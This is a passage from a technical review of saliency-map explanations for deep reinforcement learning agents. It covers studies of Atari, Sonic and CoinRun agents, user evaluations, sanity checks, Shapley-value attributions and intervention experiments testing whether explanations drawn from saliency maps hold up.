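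Everyone saw the plain videos first, which weakens the result. When the maps appeared, the students had already watched the same play and answered the same question, and the new green dots were an obvious clue about what had changed. A second group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much of the improvement came from the maps. The rise from 35.5% to 58.1% is also a net gain of only seven people. If exactly seven changed their minds, all towards the control agent, chance is an unlikely explanation (sign test, p ≈ 0.016). If ten moved towards it and three away, the evidence is weaker (p ≈ 0.09), and the published percentages fit both cases.

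### Scoreboards, clouds and bricks

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added. They trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving right, and tested them on 11 others. Blur-based maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. All of these change as Sonic advances, so in a familiar level they indicate how far the agent has got.

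To check this, Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the full training reward of 5,000. When they trained agents with the scoreboard blacked out, average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The scoreboard harmed generalisation, but it was a small part of the problem, because test reward was still at most a quarter of the training reward.

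They call this observational overfitting, in which an agent depends on features of the image that have nothing to do with how the game works. They describe the image in level $\theta$ as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

where $f$ produces what is the same in every level, such as enemies and items, $g_\theta$ produces what varies, such as the background, and $h$ combines them. A simple linear control problem shows why reward can't rule out the wrong solution. Suppose that $f(s)$ and $g_\theta(s)$ each contain enough information to recover the whole state. With a single training level, a policy can put a weight of $\alpha$ on the first and $1-\alpha$ on the second, and it will act identically whatever $\alpha$ is. Only $\alpha = 1$ is safe in a new level. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random start can't remove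 the part that depends on $g_\theta$.

More recently, *Attention Trajectories* used saliency to predict which Breakout agents would fail when the bricks changed colour. Late in training, about 60% of the saliency of DQN and QR-DQN agents fell on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. (QR-DQN is a variant of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of returns.) When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks affected none of the agents. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO had similar training scores, so scores alone would not have revealed QR-DQN's weakness.

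A modified Pong with a second, worthless ball gave a similar result. Saliency maps still showed some saliency on the second ball, and in 100 trials where agents could reach only one ball, they sometimes went for the worthless one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences.

### Finding and removing features in CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, went a step further and used their maps to change an agent. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent must dodge enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. They trained a PPO agent without memory for about two billion steps, then measured how features inside the network affected its value estimate. Let $A(x)$ be the activations of the third convolutional layer for frame $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$.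 Their method, integrated gradients, raises the activations gradually from zero to their real values and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha\right) \odot A(x)$$

The resulting scores add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, so they divide the value estimate among the activations. Positive scores are "good news" for the agent and negative ones "bad news". Hilton and colleagues then combined the layer's channels into a few features and found that several of these each responded to a recognisable object, such as a coin or a buzzsaw.

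The agent failed about one level in 200, and the maps usually showed why. In one case, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent, which had no memory, drifted into the buzzsaw. The maps also explained sudden errors in the value estimate, which once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a yellow-brown background shape for a coin.

They tested their interpretation by editing the network's weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen feature. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed because of each hazard.

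| Agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into buzzsaws about 34 times as often and left its other skills intact, so the feature does detect buzzsaws. But the agent did far worse when the buzzsaws themselves were invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them that the maps missed.

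The label "coin" turned out to be less informative. Other researchers later moved the coin to random places in the level, and agents trained on normal levels, including the one Hilton and colleagues had published, mostly ignored it and ran to the far end. In training, the coin had always been at the end of the level, so the network didn't have to learn to tell the two apart. Hilton and colleagues had warned about this problem. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, a network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall beside it, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the same value in training, but their saliency maps would look quite different.

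The quality of the maps also depended on how many levels the agents were trained on. Two researchers judged 84% of the features interpretable on average for agents trained on 100,000 levels, compared with 20% for agents trained on only 100. These ratings were subjective (for one of the 100-level agents, the two gave 52.5% and 8.75%), and the researchers could sometimes guess which agent they were rating. Still, the agents with few interpretable features also did badly in new levels. If this holds more widely, saliency maps will be hardest to read for the overfitted agents that most need checking.

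### Do the maps help people?

All of these interpretations came from researchers who knew the networks well. Few studies have tested whether other people can use the maps. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study. Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on people using chess positions and reported that its maps were more interpretable than those of earlier methods. But this was a comparison between saliency maps, so it provides little evidence about whether a map is better than none.

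Anderson, Dodge and colleagues made that comparison in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). In their study, 124 people with no background in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. One group saw only the game. Another also saw saliency maps, which the researchers introduced as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". A third saw the game with reward bars, which split each Q-value into parts, such as the expected gain from destroying an enemy fort and the expected loss from damaging a friendly one. The last group saw the game with both the maps and the bars.

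At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Across all participants, seeing reward bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012), but seeing saliency maps did not (p = 0.086). The maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, but the evidence is weak. Of the 15 participants who mentioned this, 10 had seen maps, and seven or eight would be expected by chance because about half of all participants had seen them.

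Participants also predicted each of 14 moves before seeing the explanation for it. No explanation helped consistently, and nobody's predictions improved over the session. On three of the moves, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some people with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen, and that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

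Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, suspected that maps of single decisions would be more useful if people saw them at the right moments. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One played for the normal score, one had an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts, and one earned reward only for eating power pills. Each of 134 online participants watched five short clips of each agent. Some participants saw clips from random moments, while others saw clips chosen by an algorithm that picked varied moments at which the best action had a much higher Q-value than the second best. Half of each group saw the clips with saliency maps made by relevance propagation.

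| Task | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Chosen clips | Chosen clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the objects that matter to each agent (average score) | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Picking the better of two agents (correct answers) | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Choosing better clips made a clear difference to both tasks. Adding maps produced no significant improvement in either, and with random clips, people who saw maps scored lower at identifying objects. The most promising results were the rise from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062) and an improvement in written descriptions of the agents' strategies among people who saw chosen clips (p = 0.088). With only about 33 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants also made little use of the maps, mentioning them in fewer than a third of the explanations they gave for their answers. Some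 people in pilot studies misread the maps, thinking that an agent whose saliency was spread over the screen was considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was important.

Later researchers took these results as a reason to try other explanations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) used reward bars as its baseline partly because saliency maps had proved less helpful. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) showed participants game frames that had been altered so that the agent would choose a different action. These frames helped participants understand the agents' strategies, but participants did not find them satisfying.

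Saliency maps did worst among the explanation methods that Towers and colleagues compared. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour at one moment. Participants were right 53.0% of the time after watching a video of the agent in a similar situation, 34.9% with a forecast of its rewards, 28.7% with a description of its next move, and 22.5% with a SARFA saliency map. With 400 answers per method, the SARFA result is statistically indistinguishable from the 25% expected from guessing.

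Participants didn't realise how badly they were doing. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about SARFA maps, but only about 24% of those 188 were right. For all four goals, the most common answer was wrong. For example, participants most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assume an agent with a given goal will use the same parts of the screen that they would use themselves.

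Identifying an agent's goal from a map of a single decision was hard, whereas the video showed the agent's behaviour directly. Towers and colleagues also acknowledge that they should have checked whether participants were paying attention, and that some found the instructions confusing. But the contrast with the hint-pixel survey makes sense. The students in that survey only had to notice that an agent was using a part of the screen it had no good reason to use, which a saliency map shows directly. To identify a goal, people had to work out why the agent was using the marked area, and they mostly inferred the reason from their own idea of how to play.

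## Does a saliency map reflect what the network computes?

A saliency map can look convincing and still misrepresent the network. Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the network uses. Researchers have no correct map to compare against, so they rely mostly on two computational tests. The parameter-randomisation test, often called a sanity check, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. The map should then change. Input degradation removes parts of the image in order of saliency. If the map is faithful, removing the most salient parts should change the output fastest.

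### Replacing the learned weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the observation that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture without using a neural network. One of their tests randomises the output layer of a trained network, then the layers below it one by one, and compares each new map with the original. Another trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and checks whether its maps differ from the first network's.

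On image classifiers, ordinary gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Grad-CAM weights each channel of a convolutional layer by the average gradient of the chosen output and adds up the weighted channels. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the pixel scores no longer matched those in the original map. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input's shape appears in the map whatever the weights are.

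Huber and colleagues ran the randomisation test on DQN agents that they had trained, one for each of four Atari games. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well, and Frostbite and Pac-Man badly. For 1,000 frames per game, the researchers made maps with five methods that alter the frame: occlusion sensitivity, RISE, LIME, SARFA and the blur-based method of Greydanus and colleagues.

Maps from occlusion sensitivity, RISE and SARFA clearly depended on the learned weights. LIME passed on two of three similarity measures but failed on the one that compares edges, probably because it cuts a given frame into the same segments whatever the weights are. Randomizing the output layer changed the blur-based maps only a little, although this layer turns the network's features into Q-values. Using black circles instead of blur made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action's Q-value,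 instead of the changes in all the Q-values, made the maps far more sensitive to the weights.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that blurring the ball changes two hidden units by (2, 0), blurring the score display changes them by (0, 1), and the Q-values of two actions equal the first and second unit respectively. The blur-based scores are $\tfrac{1}{2}(2^2) = 2$ for the ball and $\tfrac{1}{2}(1^2) = 0.5$ for the display. If the first action instead has output weights (0.6, 0.8) and the second has (−0.8, 0.6), blurring the ball changes the Q-values by (1.2, −1.6) and blurring the display changes them by (0.8, 0.6), so the scores stay at 2 and 0.5. But blurring the display, which used to leave the first action's Q-value unchanged, now changes that value by 0.8. These weights preserve the scores exactly, while random weights would preserve them only roughly.

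In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro disputed the verdict on guided backpropagation, at least for agents. They compared six gradient-based methods on Breakout and Seaquest agents and found that guided backpropagation gave the clearest and steadiest maps, while ordinary gradients were too noisy to be useful. Guided backpropagation also helped them find mistakes in their code. One agent was scoring more than 3,000 points, but the maps of its value stream were chaotic, and they traced this to a wrongly connected layer and an error in merging the two streams. In another Seaquest agent, the maps marked a fish at the submarine's usual depth more strongly than fish elsewhere, whereas an edge detector would have outlined all the fish in the same way. They concluded that the agent had learned to stay at one depth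 and shoot left or right.

This is useful evidence that the maps depend on the network, but Rosynski and colleagues judged them by eye and did not randomise the weights. They also found no visible relation between the areas Grad-CAM marked and the action the agent took, even though Grad-CAM is specific to one action. So in this study Grad-CAM could not show why the agent moved as it did, although it had passed the test on classifiers, while a method that had failed that test was good for finding bugs.

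### What passing the test establishes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some failures come from the images and not from the saliency method. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, and both maps will then correctly mark it. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network had to ignore part of the image. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation marked the right object for each network, and its maps differed from those of a random network. Many Atari frames, like the digit pictures, show a few bright objects on a plain background, so similar maps before and after randomising the network may be weaker evidence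 against a saliency method in Atari.

The test can also favour bad maps. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) proved that maps of pure noise score very well when the test uses a common similarity measure, because two noisy maps have almost nothing in common. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain their good results. When Binder and colleagues tested maps by covering parts of the image instead, guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient methods. They also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the upper layers cannot respond to it, so a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomisation.

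Some similarity after randomisation therefore does not prove a fault. The result for blur-based maps is still a problem for explaining a single action, because the score combines the effects on every action.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and this made gradient methods look worse. The other version randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

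$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map of the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the pixel scores, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the range of possible values. Under this version, guided backpropagation ranked above ordinary gradients, reversing the earlier order. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods passed if the test is treated as pass or fail, but none scored well and no method was best throughout.

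Passing the test shows only that the weights affect the map. A map of random noise would pass if the weights were used to seed the random number generator, and so would a map that marked the least important pixels instead of the most important.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures saliency on the same frames throughout training, so any change in the totals must come from the network. An edge detector would give the same totals every time. The study also repeats its key results with gradients, SmoothGrad and blur. Agreement between these methods makes it less likely that a quirk of one method produced a result, though they could still share a flaw.

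### Uncovering the frame piece by piece

Input degradation removes pixels in order of salience to test whether a map ranks them correctly. Huber and colleagues reversed the test, because removing pixels is too similar to how their five methods make maps. They covered the whole frame, then uncovered 84 pixels (about 1.2% of the frame) at a time, starting with the most salient. They fed each partly covered frame to the agent and plotted its output. If the map is right, the output should rise early, giving a large area under the curve.

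They ran the test with two coverings, black and random noise, and measured two outputs. One was the Q-value of the chosen action, divided by its value for the intact frame. This mainly reflects how good the agent thinks the situation is. The other was the action's advantage, which they estimated by subtracting the average Q-value of all the actions:

$$A(I,a) = q(I,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} q(I,a')$$

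The table gives the best method in each case and its score, with the score of a random map in brackets.

| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Blur-based 0.38 (0.40) |
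| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |

No method did well on every test. When parts of the image were covered with noise, a random map beat all five methods at finding what mattered for the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. RISE came closest to doing well on all of them, but it was far behind the methods that suited a particular test.

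Huber and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a method based on what they want to explain and which alteration makes sense in the game. Occlusion sensitivity was generally better at explaining the agent's estimate of the situation, and SARFA at explaining its choice of action, with Breakout as the main exception. In Pac-Man, the other methods often marked the score display, but none of the SARFA maps examined did. A player can tell a lot from the score about how the game is going but doesn't need it to choose a move.

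The scores depended heavily on the kind of alteration used in the test. In Pac-Man, the background is black, so covering something in black works like deleting it. On the Q-value test, occlusion with black patches scored 3.08 with a black covering but only 0.54 with noise. Occlusion with grey patches scored 0.32 with a black covering and 2.98 with noise.

The scores need some caution. The Q-value curves all end at 1, so a score well above 1 means that the agent valued partly covered frames more highly than the real one. This looks more like a network reacting oddly to strange images than an agent recovering the information it needs. Huber and colleagues also tuned the methods on the insertion test itself, trying 4,918 settings on ten frames, and used only one agent per game. The finding that the best method depends on the question is probably more reliable than any particular ranking.

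### An action, a prediction or a reward

The distinction between value and choice still leaves out how well the agent actually does. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate all three using an idea from game theory. A Shapley value divides the result of a team effort fairly among the players. Here the players are the features of a state, such as the agent's coordinates, and $v(C)$ is the result when only the features in the set $C$ are known. With $n$ features, the contribution of feature $i$ is

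$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \not\ni i} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

This is the gain from revealing feature $i$, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. The meaning of the explanation depends on what $v$ measures.

If $v$ is the probability of an action, the Shapley values explain the agent's behaviour. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent at a junction where the left and right routes are equally short. It turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign gets a large share of the credit for the turn, but removing it would not make the journey longer.

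If $v$ is the value function, Shapley values explain a prediction. In a small grid where moving north is always best, the predicted return is 8 from the two squares in the lower row and 9 from the two in the upper row. With no information, the average prediction is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces it to 8, whether or not the column is already known, so the row's Shapley value is −0.5. But the agent would go north and earn 8 even without knowing its row, so that knowledge contributes nothing to its reward.

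Noughts and crosses shows the opposite mismatch, where features the agent needs get no credit. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value function predicts zero in every position, and every square gets a Shapley value of zero. Yet the agent has to see the opponent's two marks in a row to know that it must block. Beechey and colleagues therefore propose a further version in which $v$ measures performance, taking into account how the agent's behaviour would change if it could not see a feature.

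Most of the saliency maps described so far explain an action or a prediction. To find out whether a feature affects reward, researchers have to let the agent play without it, as Shi and colleagues did when they had their Duckietown agent drive with masked frames.

Earlier studies often applied SHAP, a package for estimating Shapley values, directly to a policy or value function. SHAP treats features as independent, so it can combine values from different states into a state that could never occur. Beechey and colleagues instead average over states that the agent visits and that match the known features. But $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets, so exact calculation is infeasible for thousands of pixels. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes larger problems practical by training models to estimate the values.

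### What an attribution can't tell you

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the result with all the features and the result with none, a property called completeness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that completeness can make an explanation misleading. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

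Suppose two agents' value estimates depend on a single feature $x$, and both estimates are 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the current value $x = 1$. Completeness gives $x$ a score of 1 for both agents. But the first estimate may rise steadily with $x$, while the second climbs to 2 at $x = 0.8$ and is falling by $x = 1$. A small increase in $x$ would then raise the first estimate and lower the second. If the second estimate had fallen to 0 by $x = 1$, $x$ would get a score of 0 even though the estimate was changing rapidly there.

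Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no way of interpreting such scores can be relied on to beat random guessing about what happens when a feature changes. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean every map is wrong. But they also found failures on average, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

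The theorem applies directly to the integrated gradients that Hilton and colleagues used in CoinRun. A positive score for a coin does not establish that adding another coin would raise the value estimate, so they were right to test their interpretation by editing the network. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary gradients, which are reliable for very small changes, or blur-based maps and SARFA, whose scores don't add up in the way it requires. A blur-based score measures how blurring a spot changed the network's output, but it doesn't reliably predict what would happen if an object there, such as a ball, moved.

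*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a complete ranking of correlated features can't be both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models, because the models themselves may rank the features in opposite orders. The coin and the wall at the end of a CoinRun level are correlated in this way. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features one at a time can fail even for very simple functions with one correlated group, and that scoring groups of features can avoid the problem. This supports scoring whole objects rather than pixels, although the coin and the wall might then have to count as one group.

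Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, to test whether a Pac-Man agent's moves depend on the score display, a researcher could replace the digits with hundreds of other scores and count how often the chosen action changes.

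## Do explanations drawn from saliency maps survive experiment?

Even a faithful map can lead to a wrong explanation. A gap in Breakout's brick wall may affect the network's output, but a researcher who says the agent is aiming at the gap has added a guess about what the agent has learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen looked at how often researchers had tested such guesses, then tested three themselves. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for coming up with explanations but can't establish them. Later work has paired saliency with experiments from the start, and some of its explanations have held up better.

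### How researchers had used the maps

Atrey and colleagues started with 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map: gradient maps, blur-based maps, object saliency maps, or maps from an attention mechanism inside the agent. Eleven of these papers used maps as evidence about an agent and made 46 claims in total, all about Atari games. In every claim, the papers took the salient area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 (87%) they also proposed a reason for the agent's behaviour. They gave further evidence for only three claims (7%).

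Some of the claims described agents as if they were human players. One was that an agent playing the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance". The evidence was that its saliency moved from the cars to the mileage display when it had only 13 cars left to pass. Another was that an agent in Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would disprove the Seaquest claim, since nobody had said what misunderstanding would look like in a network.

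The three claims with further evidence show how such claims can be checked. Annasamy and Sycara (2019) suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they placed an extra pellet next to a familiar one, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned the triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2018) suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air. They watched it play more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

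The 7% figure is a share of claims, not of papers. In the list that Atrey and colleagues published, 17 of the 46 claims come from a single paper, *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang and colleagues, 2018), and another eight from Greydanus and colleagues. Two of the 11 papers tested at least one explanation, which is a higher share than 7% but still a minority. The survey also leaves out tests of the maps themselves, such as the hint-pixel experiment.

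### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues used a causal diagram to explain why a map alone can't settle these questions. In simplified form, it is a loop:

$$\text{game state} \;\xrightarrow{\;F\;}\; \text{pixels} \;\rightarrow\; \text{logits} \;\rightarrow\; \text{action} \;\rightarrow\; \text{next game state}$$

The game state holds facts such as the ball's position and which bricks remain, and the function $F$ draws it on the screen. A saliency method that alters the frame changes the pixels directly, bypassing $F$, so it can create an image that no game state would produce. But the explanations are about things in the game state, such as tunnels and enemies, and about behaviour over many time steps. A researcher has to look at a bright area on the map and some play and infer what idea the agent might have learned, but many different ideas could produce the same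 bright area.

The diagram leads to a distinction between three kinds of intervention.

| Intervention | Changes pixels | Changes game state | Changes the concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Mirroring the whole scene |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Teleporting the agent to a new position |

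Most saliency methods distort the image. Painting out an object may or may not preserve the image's meaning, depending on the question. Atrey and colleagues argue that the best test of an explanation is a change that does preserve it. For example, an agent that has learned about tunnels should still recognize a tunnel that has been moved.

They also propose a standard form for claims:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\} \text{ are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\}, \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

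Written out, the Breakout claim has three parts that an experiment could contradict: the bricks are salient, the agent has therefore learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and this leads it to move the paddle so that the ball goes there. To be testable too, the Seaquest diver claim would have to specify what the network represents and what the agent would do if it represented the diver correctly.

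They ran their tests in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly and have the game draw the result. They trained A2C agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player must cover every passage of a grid while avoiding enemies. They made gradient, blur-based and object saliency maps for the same altered states, and measured an object's saliency as the average over a box around it.

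The tests reasonably assume that a fixed representation should produce roughly the same saliency wherever the object is, but an agent could recognise tunnels everywhere and still respond more strongly to one that the ball is about to enter. Saliency describes the output in one state, so it can change even when the agent's knowledge has not.

### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

Greydanus and colleagues described their Breakout agent as entering a tunnelling mode once part of the wall became salient. Atrey and colleagues took a frame in which the tunnel was bright on the saliency map and moved the brick pattern sideways. The tunnel's saliency weakened when they moved the bricks left and grew when they moved them right. The paddle was on the right of the screen, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks. The original saliency pattern didn't reappear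 then, or when they mirrored the ball, paddle and bricks together.

The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was, which rules out the general claim that the agent responds to tunnels as such. The agent may still have learned to aim at tunnels on one side only, if it nearly always tunnelled there during training. A network of this kind flattens its feature grid before the final layers, so it has separate weights for each location, and nothing in its design makes it treat a tunnel on the right like one on the left. Atrey and colleagues also measured only saliency. They did not check where the agent sent the ball after the tunnel had moved, which is the behaviour the claim was about.

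In Amidar, the score display was often as salient as the player's figure. This may have been because the agent used the score to track its progress. In a game without randomness, the same score tends to come up at the same point of the route. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed score, in four ways, and followed 50 games per change for 1,000 time steps. All four changes affected the agent's total reward, typically because it died early. But the saliency of the score display over time stayed very close to normal.

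They compared each altered game with the original at every time step and correlated the difference in reward with the difference in saliency.

| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Blur-based | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
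| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The paper's text describes the object saliency results as insignificant for all but one of the four changes, but its table gives very small p-values for three of them. These p-values mean little because they match a calculation with about 1,000 independent observations, and successive moments of a game are not independent. Atrey and colleagues also set saliency to zero after an agent's death and carried its last reward forward, so an early death shifts both quantities and could produce a weak correlation by itself.

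The maps did correctly identify the score as something that affected the agent, which played worse when the score was changed. They could not show which scores would harm its play most or what the agent was using the score for. Object saliency compares the agent's output on the original frame with its output when the score is painted out, and the difference can be equally large whether the digits are the usual ones or nonsense. The agent may have been using the score to track where it was in the game, as the explanation proposed, or it may have played worse because it had never seen those digits at that point in the game.

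The last test examined the impression that enemies in Amidar became more salient as they approached the player, which would suggest that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of play, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relation between the object saliency of the five enemies and their distance from the player. Saliency clearly rose as one enemy approached (correlation −0.275) but fell slightly as another did (0.119). When they moved salient enemies closer and further away, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was close to statistical significance.

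The result is less clear for blur-based maps. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for these maps either, but their figures show a weak one in the expected direction for all five enemies during normal play, from −0.19 to −0.32. After they moved the enemies, the correlation was significant for only one (−0.126, p = 0.01), but they had fewer observations for the other four. For gradient maps after the move, the table gives the slope, correlation and p-value all as exactly 0. This must be an error or failed measurement, because a correlation of zero has a p-value of 1.

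A linear correlation may also miss a real relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. An agent that ignores enemies until they are a few steps away, then reacts sharply, would be good at avoiding them. But its enemies would have the same low saliency at most distances, so the overall correlation would be weak. Comparing the closest enemies with the rest would have been a fairer test of the claim.

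### How far the conclusion reaches

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps as "an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory tool". Their evidence comes from two games and one training algorithm, which is enough to support part of this recommendation. A single convincing counterexample refutes the claim that readers can rely on a natural reading of a map without further evidence, and the tunnel example comes close to being one. Atrey and colleagues also say that they chose the agent arbitrarily, because they wanted to demonstrate a method.

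All three claims failed, but Atrey and colleagues had picked them for being unusual, interesting or popular, so the tests can't show how often such readings are wrong. They tested only feed-forward networks playing games without randomness, and they note that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with memory. They also didn't test more modest claims, such as "changing this object will change what the agent does", which the score experiment suggests may do considerably better.

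*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) adds a case from a third game and a different algorithm. Saliency maps of DQN agents playing Pong marked the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent was watching the opponent in order to send the ball past it. The agent won easily in the normal game, but when the researchers hid the opponent, it could no longer return the ball. An agent that used the opponent only for aiming should still have been able to hit the ball. It was more likely using the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball up and down, to work out where to move its own.

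Here, too, the map marked an object that affected the agent's play, and the obvious explanation for the marking was wrong. However, the agent had never encountered a Pong screen without an opponent, so it might have failed because the image was unfamiliar. Hiding another object of the same size would help to show whether it failed for that reason or because it relied on the opponent.

### Measuring saliency object by object

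One answer to this critique is to stop interpreting single maps. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, published in 2019, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues had already tracked how saliency moved between objects while DQN agents learned Breakout. They saved each network 200 times during training and ran all the saved versions on the same recorded frames. For each object, they calculated

$$r = \frac{R_o / A_o}{R_f / A_f}$$

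where $R_o$ and $A_o$ are the object's relevance and its area in pixels, and $R_f$ and $A_f$ are the same quantities for the whole frame. If the ball's region covers 36 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame and receives 5% of the relevance, $r$ is 9.8, so its pixels have almost ten times the average relevance. Dividing by area makes it possible to compare a small ball with a larger paddle.

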